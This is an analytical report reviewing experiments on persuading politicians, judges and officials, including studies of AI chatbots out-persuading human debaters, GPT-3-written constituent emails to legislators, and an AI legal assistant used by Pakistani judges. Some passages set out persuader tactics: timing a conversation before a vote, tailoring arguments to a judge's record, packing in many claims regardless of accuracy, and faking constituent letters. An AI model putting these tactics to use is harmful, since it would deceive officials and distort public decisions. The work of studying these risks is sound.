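For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. These members were all constituents who had donated to political campaigns. The organisation revealed the donations to some offices, chosen at random, and described the members to the others only as constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when offices were told that the members had donated.

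The experiment measured who came to the meeting, and a senior policymaker who attends may still reject the request. But access matters even if the argument stays the same. If a lobbyist's argument would shift a legislator by 10 percentage points in a meeting, raising the chance of that meeting from 5% to 20% raises the expected shift from 0.5 to 2 points.

### What politicians do with evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied whether 764 local officials in Brazil believed research findings once they had seen them. About half were mayors, and most of the others were local legislators or heads of municipal departments. During breaks at conferences, each official estimated on a tablet how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The tablet then offered them the result of a real study, chosen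 at random from four. They could bid for it with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Most received the result whatever they bid, so the researchers could also observe officials who had little interest in it.

On average, officials revised their estimates about a third of the way toward the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.5 standard deviations and then read of a gain of 0.2 would have revised the estimate to about 0.4. Responses varied widely, and about a quarter of officials did not change their estimates at all.

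Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than a simple model of rational learning would justify. A study in Colombia had 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so under this model officials should have given it 11 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs. They gave it 1.8 times as much. For two US studies, the ratio should have been 38 and was 5.4. The researchers can't say whether officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little. If officials trusted the small ones too much, an advocate could exploit this by citing small studies with striking results. The two smaller studies here did report the larger effects.

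The Brazilian officials showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed their existing beliefs, or of responding more to good news about the programme than to bad, though other studies have found both tendencies. Vivalt and Coville found that policy professionals, mostly based in the UK and the US, responded more to good news than to bad, which would leave them too optimistic about the policies they run. Like the Brazilian officials, these professionals also paid too little attention to how precise an estimate was.

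*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians' prior attitudes biased how they interpreted information. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but prior attitudes had more influence when the politicians received more evidence.

The subject probably explains much of the difference. In Brazil, officials judged how well a preschool programme works, and left and right have no obvious reason to disagree about that. An official can revise such an estimate without giving up a commitment or annoying supporters. When evidence bears on something a politician has long campaigned for, accepting it is harder, and a longer briefing gives her more material to pick from selectively. Sending more evidence to a sceptical politician may therefore make her harder to persuade.

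Another reason for caution about the Brazilian result is that the officials gave their new estimates minutes after reading the study. Some may have moved towards its findings because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

### From a 45-minute talk to a changed policy

Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids both problems, because it measured what municipalities did one to two years later. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a talk on raising local tax revenue. The presenter described research showing that more people pay their taxes if the government sends them a reminder letter. The talk lasted 45 minutes including questions, and each mayor left with a printed summary.

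Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 32% used reminders. The researchers estimate that attending the talk raised this share by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points.

The 10.3-point effect applies only to mayors who attended the session. About 38% of those invited did, and attendance was more likely among younger and college-educated mayors. The average effect across everyone invited is about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3). A persuader deciding whether to hold such a session should use the 4-point figure, because it accounts for the chance that the target doesn't attend.

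Several details suggest that the change was real. Tax officials reported almost the same increase in the use of reminders as mayors did, and they had less reason to say what the researchers wanted to hear. The talk had no effect on municipalities' use of electronic procurement, which it did not cover, or on their use of financial incentives for paying tax on time. It also changed beliefs. The presenter had put the effect of reminders on tax compliance at about 12%. Estimates by mayors and their officials were off by about 7 percentage points on average, and attendance brought them about 1.4 points closer to the presenter's figure. Mayors must have passed some of the information on to the tax office, perhaps through the printed summary.

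It is less clear whether the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. At the talk, they also heard about reminder letters and were reminded that tax collection matters, so a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. The distinction matters little for getting the letters sent, but if a recommendation alone would have been enough, the mayors might also have adopted a bad idea.

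The conditions were also unusually favourable. Reminder letters cost little, bring in money and offend few people. The mayors had told the researchers in advance that they wanted more revenue. Researchers from well-known universities organised the talk with an association that most Brazilian municipalities belong to. Brazilian mayors have wide authority to act alone. They would have been less likely to adopt an expensive or controversial proposal from a stranger, particularly if it also needed a council's approval.

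### Calls, dinners and votes

Votes in a legislature are harder to change than administrative habits, because each member's choice is public and party leaders often care about it. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested whether phone calls from constituents could change votes. Members of Michigan's state legislature were randomly assigned to receive calls about an anti-bullying bill or no calls.

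A consulting firm phoned constituents in Michigan, read them a short description of a bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then connected those who agreed to the legislator's office (LSE, 2015). Legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. At that rate, calling all 148 members of Michigan's legislature would have gained about 17 votes.

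The number of calls seems to have mattered less than whether there were any. Some legislators were due to receive 22 calls, some 33 and some 65. The effect was slightly weaker in the group due to receive 65, though the samples were too small for a reliable comparison. In an earlier experiment that Bergan ran in New Hampshire, an average of three messages raised support for a bill by about 20 points. If a few messages produce most of the effect, 20,000 letters like those sent to the air board in Los Angeles may add little to what the first few dozen accomplish. The volume may still matter if officials take it as a sign of public opinion.

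The Michigan callers were real constituents who agreed with what they said, but the method still gave legislators a selective picture. A member who took 22 calls in favour of the bill did not hear from the people who had declined to call, or learn that a firm had prompted the callers. Astroturfing goes further by inventing the supporters. Researchers have since tested how legislators respond to AI-written letters.

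Professional lobbyists have had mixed results. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbyist in a US state legislature and randomised where she approached legislators. Meeting them socially, such as over a meal, increased their public support for her client's policy much more than meeting them in their offices. The social setting may have made legislators more receptive, or it may have given the lobbyist more time with them.

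In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) ran four field experiments in two state legislatures and found that direct lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support for the policies in question.

The null results are less surprising than they sound, because an experiment measures the effect of one additional approach on top of everything else legislators hear from colleagues, donors, party leaders and rival lobbyists. Members in the control group may already have heard the same case from someone else. Skilled lobbyists also concentrate on undecided members whose votes matter, while many of the members approached in a randomised trial made up their minds long ago. The null results are therefore good evidence that routine lobbying of a typical legislator achieves little, but weaker evidence about a well-chosen approach to a swing vote.

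### Which attempts worked

Most of the successful requests were easy for the official to grant. Reminder letters brought mayors money they wanted. Support for an anti-bullying bill is easy to defend to voters. The judges did not face elections, and several said the course was most useful where the law was unclear and they had to decide one way or the other anyway. In each case the persuader offered a reason to choose one acceptable option over another. None of these experiments shows an official abandoning a position central to their career.

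Officials also responded to senders whose opinions they had reason to care about. Constituents can vote a legislator out, and donors can stop giving. The economists and the Brazilian association offered expertise and had no obvious stake in a particular case or municipality, though the economists' sponsors did. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide by an education advocacy group, similarly advises campaigners to use surveys of constituents, examples from other communities and academic sources. These signals of credibility are useful to busy officials, but a dishonest persuader would try to fake them.

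Time and setting seem to matter too, though the evidence does not isolate them. The course gave its teachers two weeks with each judge and years of follow-up, and the effect on votes against agencies lasted. A 45-minute talk was enough for reminder letters, which involve one simple decision. An AI adviser that an official consults every day could provide instruction over a long period, as the course did, but it couldn't provide dinner or a campaign donation. Whether it could have a similar effect depends on how much of the judges' change came from the ideas, which the Manne study leaves unresolved.

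Small samples especially limit what researchers can learn about votes. Suppose a lobbyist approaches half of a 100-member chamber whose members would otherwise split evenly. The standard error of the difference between the two halves is then √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points, so researchers can't distinguish an observed effect from chance unless it is roughly 20 points. A real effect of 5 points would usually look like no effect, and in the rare cases where it reached significance, it would look at least about four times its true size. Adjusting for members' earlier votes, as Bergan and Cole did, can reduce this problem, but it remains serious. Positive and null results can therefore come from the same modest effect.

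Most of the estimates that reached or approached statistical significance are between 6 and 20 percentage points, with wide uncertainty ranges. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a good argument from a trusted source on an open question shifts a receptive official's choice by 10 points. That guess is too high for an unsolicited approach from a stranger on a partisan question, where the true effect may be close to zero.

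Judges and elected politicians appear in most of these studies, but civil servants appear mainly in minor roles, such as the Brazilian tax officials and the utility regulators. For executives, the nearest evidence that Ash and colleagues mention is a study by Giorcelli, who found that management training improved the performance of Italian firms. That finding provides little evidence about whether a chief executive could be persuaded to approve a merger.

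## What experiments on the public show, and whether officials react alike

Most experiments on AI persuasion have tested paid volunteers from online survey panels, who talk with a chatbot about a policy for a few minutes. These experiments can measure how well AI systems argue, but they don't show whether ministers or judges react to messages as the public does. Political scientists have studied that question without AI.

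### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. Researchers from three universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, and then rated it again. These chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

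The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
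| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

AI's own effect was about 13 percentage points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans.

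The researchers coached debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's average effect.

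The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and pace. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI had been producing 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI did about as well as the debaters, with a 95% range from 1.7 percentage points worse to 1.6 percentage points better.

Many official channels impose limits like these. Courts cap the length of briefs, and a public hearing may give each speaker three minutes. An AI advocate would lose much of its advantage there. Human professionals also prepare their submissions over weeks, whereas the debaters could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. AI's lead is therefore probably smaller in written submissions than in live chat. But an AI system that only equals champion debaters could hold a separate conversation with every member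 of a legislature on the same afternoon.

### Why more claims persuade more

The researchers attribute AI's lead mainly to claim density, the number of factual claims a persuader makes per conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

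Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

The reason more claims persuade people is less clear. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a listener cares about. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If a longer list works because it includes the right point, a lobbyist who already knows what worries a senator needs only that point. If the number itself impresses people, an experienced reader of briefs may have learned to discount it.

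Accuracy mattered little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). Participants had little time to look anything up and lost nothing if they were wrong. An official with staff is better placed to check, though checking 37 claims at ten minutes each would take one person about six hours.

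An earlier, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), pointed the same way. It had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a client who asks for the most persuasive system may unintentionally get a less truthful one.

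Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) complicate this account in a later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested the same instruction to use information on newer models. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 pp to 11 pp, and on average it made no clear difference. The researchers then had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for the strategies they contained. Citing explicit sources and numbers had no detectable relation to how much people's views changed. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association with persuasion, while rebutting the participant was associated with less persuasion. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only once someone has begun to agree.

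The two findings partly concern different things, because one team counted claims while the other rated how prominent the sources and numbers were. A conversation can contain dozens of claims without a single source. But the GPT-5 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding facts always helps. Claim density seems to be a good explanation of why AI is more persuasive than people who type slowly, but less useful for making a particular model more persuasive.

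### Tailoring an argument to one person

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive, although popular fears about AI persuasion often involve a system that knows its target intimately. They personalised the models, through either the information given to them or their training, using details such as a participant's initial rating of the issue, a written explanation of that rating, and nine personal details including age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 pp on average, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64 pp, and no version added more than 1 pp.

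Training and instructions mattered more. Telling the chatbot to use information raised its persuasiveness by 27%, and further training for persuasion raised it by up to 51%. In the most successful method, researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 pp to 9 pp, about the same as a much larger commercial model, but added only about 0.6 pp to leading commercial models. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in computing power, but two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 pp apart.

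A persuader therefore doesn't need the largest model or a database of voters' personal details. It is much less clear whether studying a single judge is worth the effort, because the experiment tested nothing similar.

The nine personal details gave very little information. A judge may have published hundreds of opinions, which show the arguments she has accepted, the precedents she distrusts and the kinds of harm she takes seriously. A persuader could use this record to choose a legal theory she already holds, instead of guessing her views from details such as her age and party.

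The chatbots without personal information could still adapt to what participants typed, so the 0.43 pp measures what having that information in advance adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. Knowing the reader in advance might matter more for a brief or a letter, which can't adapt while someone reads it. The 0.43 pp is also an average, and it would be the same if tailoring added 4.3 pp for one participant in ten and nothing for the rest.

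Even a small benefit from tailoring could be worth paying for when one vote matters a lot. Suppose tailoring raised one member's probability of voting yes by just 0.43 pp. For the company that stood to gain $1 billion from a nine-member commission, with a 50% chance of getting its argument read and a 0.27 chance that the member's vote was decisive, this would be worth 0.5 × 0.0043 × 0.27 × $1 billion, or about $580,000. This estimate is generous because it treats a point on an attitude scale as a point of voting probability. But the sum would pay several people to read everything the commissioner has written, and nobody could spend that much on a single voter.

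Good lawyers and lobbyists already tailor their arguments to judges and legislators, and so do their opponents. AI would make this cheaper and perhaps more thorough, but not necessarily more effective. The result is good evidence against worrying much about crude demographic targeting, but it is little evidence either way about an argument written for one well-documented person.

### Money, and how long the effect lasts

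The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured persuasion by donations of real money rather than by survey answers. Participants talked by text with an AI system or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to it. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. AI got more people to donate, and those who did gave more. This shows that AI can affect behaviour as well as stated opinions, though giving away part of a £1 bonus one has just received is very different from approving a merger.

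The researchers recontacted participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% range 0.4 to 3.3 pp). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was not clearly different from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, which leaves more room for choices in the analysis, but they used the same statistical models as before.

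Much of the loss seems to happen early. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later experiments, about a seventh remained at the follow-up. The studies used different models and participants, so the two figures don't show a single effect fading over time.

This fading protects some decisions much better than others. A voter who talks with a chatbot in spring will have largely returned to her old view by an autumn election, but a board member who talks with one the night before a vote won't have had time to. Once she has voted, it no longer matters to the persuader whether she changes her mind. A persuader who knows when a decision will be made can time the conversation accordingly. Influencing a rulemaking that takes two years would require repeated conversations, which an AI adviser in daily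 use would provide. Researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

### Chatbots, advertisements and elections

In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos in experiments involving 19,145 participants and two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition rates for undocumented immigrants. On tuition, talking with a chatbot raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 pp, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 pp. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 pp for the chatbot and 5.9 pp for the video, but the researchers took the video figure from an earlier survey and adjusted it, because a technical fault had left viewers looking at a blank page.

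These figures count people who ended up supporting a position, so they cannot be compared with those from the British experiments, which measured average movement on a 100-point scale. The chatbot also had more time, producing a median of 614 words over seven exchanges. Still, even Grok, the least persuasive model overall, did better than the videos, whereas the same group's earlier study had found no clear difference between an older model and human campaign material.

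AI that persuades people better than an advertisement may still not persuade them much. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's effect on elections. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects. Voters have loyalties that often go back to childhood, see far more messages than they can absorb and get most of their news from a few sources they trust. Simon and Altay also point out that participants in AI experiments receive money to pay attention.

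Their essay predates the 2026 experiments, but those experiments don't refute it. A skilled persuader still has to find someone who will talk for 14 minutes, and opinions about an unfamiliar policy are easier to shift than a vote for president. The argument is strong for mass persuasion, though parts of it are much weaker for elite persuasion.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* identifies attention as the main bottleneck, but officials have a duty to pay attention to submissions. The essay also allows that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate, which is more true of a technical rule on water heaters or a clause in a procurement law than of a presidential campaign. It argues that AI can improve the quality of a message but do little to make its source seem more trustworthy. This is an obstacle for an unknown AI advocate, but less of one for an AI adviser that an office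 already relies on, or for a sender who impersonates someone the office trusts.

The essay's point about loyalties and incentives applies at least as strongly to decision makers. People rarely act on messages that conflict with what they want, and a legislator whose party, donors and voters all want the same thing has more to lose by changing sides than a survey participant does.

### Do officials react like the public?

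Political scientists have often run the same experiment on officials and on ordinary citizens. In a 2022 article, Joshua Kertzer compared the results of 26 such studies. The officials included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each of 162 treatments, such as a change in the wording of a scenario, Kertzer asked whether it affected officials and the public differently. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined his data in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*.

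The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 162 comparisons. If both groups had reacted identically, about 8 would have been significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so Kertzer corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 19 differences, or 12%, remained significant. He concluded that officials and the public do not differ significantly in their reactions 88% of the time.

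Guntermann and Lenz found that this similarity is limited evidence that the chatbot experiments apply to officials, because two groups that both ignore a treatment will show no difference, and most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group. Removing placebos and non-political questions and combining similar treatments left 90 comparisons. Only 28 of these treatments had a significant effect on the public, and officials reacted differently to 12 of them (43%). Only 30 had a significant effect on officials, and the public reacted differently to 19 of them (63%). Where neither group was significantly affected, their reactions differed in 7% of comparisons.

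They warn that these subsets are too small for firm conclusions. The 63% figure probably also exaggerates the difference, because samples of officials are often small and, as in the lobbying experiments, chance tends to inflate significant results from small samples. Suppose a message truly shifts both officials and the public by 10 pp, and experiments each show it to 25 of 50 officials. About a quarter of the significant estimates for officials would still differ significantly from the public's. Public samples are usually larger, so the 43% figure is more reliable.

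On this evidence, an experiment that affects the public is only a little more likely than not to have a similar effect on officials. Where the effects differ, officials are not necessarily harder to persuade, because the percentages count differences in either direction. Officials may react more strongly than the public, or in the opposite way. In Rosenzweig's study of political violence, which Guntermann and Lenz single out, citizens expected voters to reject candidates who supported violence, while politicians, if anything, thought that supporting it might help the candidates.

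Most of these treatments are also not much like a conversation with a determined persuader. About a quarter of the 90 comparisons tested well-known psychological biases that researchers already expected both groups to share. A few came from a study of newspaper opinion articles, which are closer to such a conversation but can't answer objections. These comparisons don't show how a minister would respond to an AI system that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes.

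Kertzer also found that officials' opinions on foreign policy resemble those of citizens with similar demographic characteristics. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to who the elites are rather than to their expertise. The post's conclusion is that elites argue from the biases of their class. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram, of the University of Texas, Dallas, found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. These results undermine the idea that officials are fundamentally different from the public. But people who hold the same opinion for the same reasons can still differ in how easily they are persuaded to change it.

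Comparing participants by their knowledge of the subject is a more direct test, since decision makers are often better informed than survey volunteers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among participants at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 pp at the 75th, a difference of less than a quarter. Because these figures measure AI's advantage over people rather than its total effect, better-informed participants may have been harder for AI to persuade or easier for humans to persuade. A participant who knows more about an issue than three-quarters of an online panel may also know far less than a civil servant who has worked on it for ten years.

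The relevant expertise here is knowledge of the particular issue. A judge who is an expert on contracts may be a layperson on the chemistry in a patent case, and a minister who has just changed departments may know little about any of the issues she decides. Extending the panel's trend to such people would be guesswork, but the result gives no reason to think that ordinary expertise makes someone immune to persuasion.

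### What survey volunteers lack

Volunteers read the chatbot's words directly, while a minister may see a one-page summary by her staff. The summary may keep only three of the 37 claims, so any advantage from packing in many claims would have worked on the aide who wrote it. A good aide will also check those three. For a routine decision, an aide with no time to check may pass on whichever claims sounded best.

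The volunteers' answers also had no consequences for anyone, apart from the small donations. A politician who makes a bad decision can lose an election, and a judge can have a ruling overturned by a higher court. These risks give officials a reason to think harder, but also a reason to resist good arguments that would lose them support. High stakes may therefore make decision makers harder to mislead on open technical questions but less willing to change their minds on partisan ones.

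Nobody argued against the AI on the volunteers' behalf. In court, opposing counsel would pick out the weakest of the 37 claims and use it to discredit the rest. A rival lobbyist could do the same at a public hearing, but hardly could when an official consults an AI adviser in private. If both sides used AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility, however, that influence would then pass to the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

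The participants who switched to supporting a proposal did so in private, and most had probably never told anyone their earlier view. A legislator who has voted three times against a carbon tax, however, has a record to defend. She might find the chatbot's case for the tax convincing and still vote against it. An experiment that measures attitudes would count her as persuaded, even though the persuader would not have gained her vote.

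Someone can also influence an elected official without changing her own view of a policy, by changing her beliefs about what her voters want. The chatbot experiments did not test this. Officials' beliefs about voters are often wrong. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Many fake letters from constituents could create or deepen such a mistake.

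Changing what a politician believes about voters might still not change her vote. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Adam Thal said he had found that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles, and that correcting the mistake did little to change their opinions. But a politician can learn that hardship is less common than she thought without fearing for her seat. A belief that thousands of voters are angry about a bill bears more directly on her chances of reelection, so she may be quicker to act on it.

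## Experiments that put AI in front of officials, judges and executives

A fake letter can change a politician's beliefs about her voters only if her office thinks it is real. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether state legislators' offices across the United States would take AI-written emails for real ones. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, their account for Brookings, reports that they sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the others.

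The letters took a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing or taxes. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that the researchers gave GPT-3 twelve letters written by students, one for each side of each issue. GPT-3 then wrote 100 new letters for each side of each issue, and each legislator received about five emails in all.

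Legislators' offices replied to 17.3% of the letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by AI. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but a campaign could make up for it by sending 12% more letters. There was almost no gap on gun control and health care, while offices answered the AI letters about 4 percentage points less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

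Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, since a busy office is unlikely to answer a letter that is obviously machine-written. This measure is rough because more than four in five letters of either kind got no reply, and an aide may politely answer a letter she doubts. Students, not actual constituents, wrote the human letters for the experiment. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-3 could imitate a constituent almost as well as a student could, but real constituents might have received more replies than either.

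Some legislators later explained how they recognised fakes. One AI letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Others didn't mention the district. A few legislators represented so few people that they could spot a fake by its unfamiliar name, but members of Congress have far too many constituents to do this. Newer models also make fewer mistakes like the one in the Johnson letter, and a campaign can easily give them a real name and local details.

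The experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed a position or a vote. In the earlier field experiments in Michigan and New Hampshire, contact from real constituents raised support for a bill by 11 to 20 points. AI letters may have a smaller effect, because the Michigan legislators received phone calls from people their offices could question, and an email may carry less weight than a call even when the office believes it.

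AI-written letters could also do harm even if they fool no one. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to become more sceptical of all written comments, including genuine ones. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study such effects, including what happens when people know that AI may have drafted a message. If legislators ignore their mail, they become harder to deceive, but constituents who write their own letters lose a way to reach them.

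### An AI assistant for Pakistan's judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which trial judges in Pakistan used an AI adviser for real cases. Unlike the legislators, who did not know that AI had written to them, the judges knew they were using AI. The researchers built the tool, JudgeGPT, with the country's judiciary. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024.

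When a judge types a question, JudgeGPT turns it into search terms and looks through 129,235 court rulings and statutes. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes an answer with footnotes to those passages. The judge can open each footnote to check the source.

The trial covered 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts. All had volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

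| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Six 90-minute lectures on using JudgeGPT and checking its answers |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law |

The JudgeGPT course greatly increased how much judges used the tool. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had access to the tool but had taken only the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts.

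The headline result, that courts resolved 6.3% more cases, comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups, because Pakistan publishes case statistics only by district. The researchers looked at whether the number of resolved cases changed more that year in districts where a larger share of judges had taken the JudgeGPT course in March 2024. They estimate that training all of a district's judges, rather than none, would add 9,239 resolved cases a year. In the median district, 20% of judges had taken the course, which gives 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848 extra cases. That is 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

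The same estimate implies that a fully trained district would resolve nearly a third more cases, a large effect given that trained judges sent the tool only about five prompts a week. The study randomised which volunteers received the course, but not how many judges volunteered in each district, and districts with many keen judges may have been improving for other reasons. Pakistan's courts closed 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023, so much else was changing. The analysis removes changes common to all districts, and districts with many trained judges looked similar beforehand to those with few. Even so, the 6.3% is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of randomised groups would be.

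### What the judges asked for

The platform saved the judges' prompts, and the researchers used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose. In nearly 60%, the judge asked for an explanation of a law, procedure or legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted JudgeGPT to write or tidy the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the decision, for example by supplying the facts and asking who should win, or by asking for a judgment without saying what it should conclude.

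By May 2026, users had held 135,021 conversations with JudgeGPT. If they delegated something substantial in a fifth of them, the tool could have influenced a ruling on about 27,000 occasions. The course seems to have reduced the risk somewhat. Judges who took it asked fewer open legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent an answer, and more often asked for help improving or summarising a text.

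But a request for a summary can also expose the user to persuasion. When a judge pastes in a document written by one party, the summary is a shorter version of that party's case. The judge may check it for factual errors without noticing which arguments it leaves out.

JudgeGPT's developers had a different kind of influence, because they gave the model standing instructions that judges could neither see nor edit. These instructions were harmless and told the model to help with legal work and cite only the cases supplied. But a developer with a preference about tenancy disputes could have added an instruction reflecting it, and judges could only have inferred this from the model's answers.

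### Did the tool change who won?

*Courts of Tomorrow* doesn't report whether JudgeGPT made judges more likely to side with landlords or tenants. If the tool had made them 5 percentage points more likely to side with landlords, the number of resolved cases could have been the same. Appeals might not have changed much either, since more tenants and fewer landlords would have appealed. In the trial, the appeal rate stayed about the same or fell slightly, and it may be years before anyone knows how often higher courts reverse the rulings.

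The researchers did check the judges' writing for bias. A language model scored more than 4,000 opinions from 0 to 3 for reasoning hostile to women, and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither access to JudgeGPT nor the course had a clear effect on these scores, though the estimates are imprecise. The scoring adjusted for which way the judge had ruled. That is reasonable for measuring biased language, but it leaves out changes in the rulings themselves, which are what a persuader would be trying to produce.

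A GPT model also compared the quality of opinions that each judge had written before and after the course, without being told which was which. It rated the later opinion higher 59% of the time for judges trained on JudgeGPT and 42% of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and the model agreed with them in 71% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%). Somebody could still steer the conclusion of a better-written opinion, which would probably be harder to fault on appeal.

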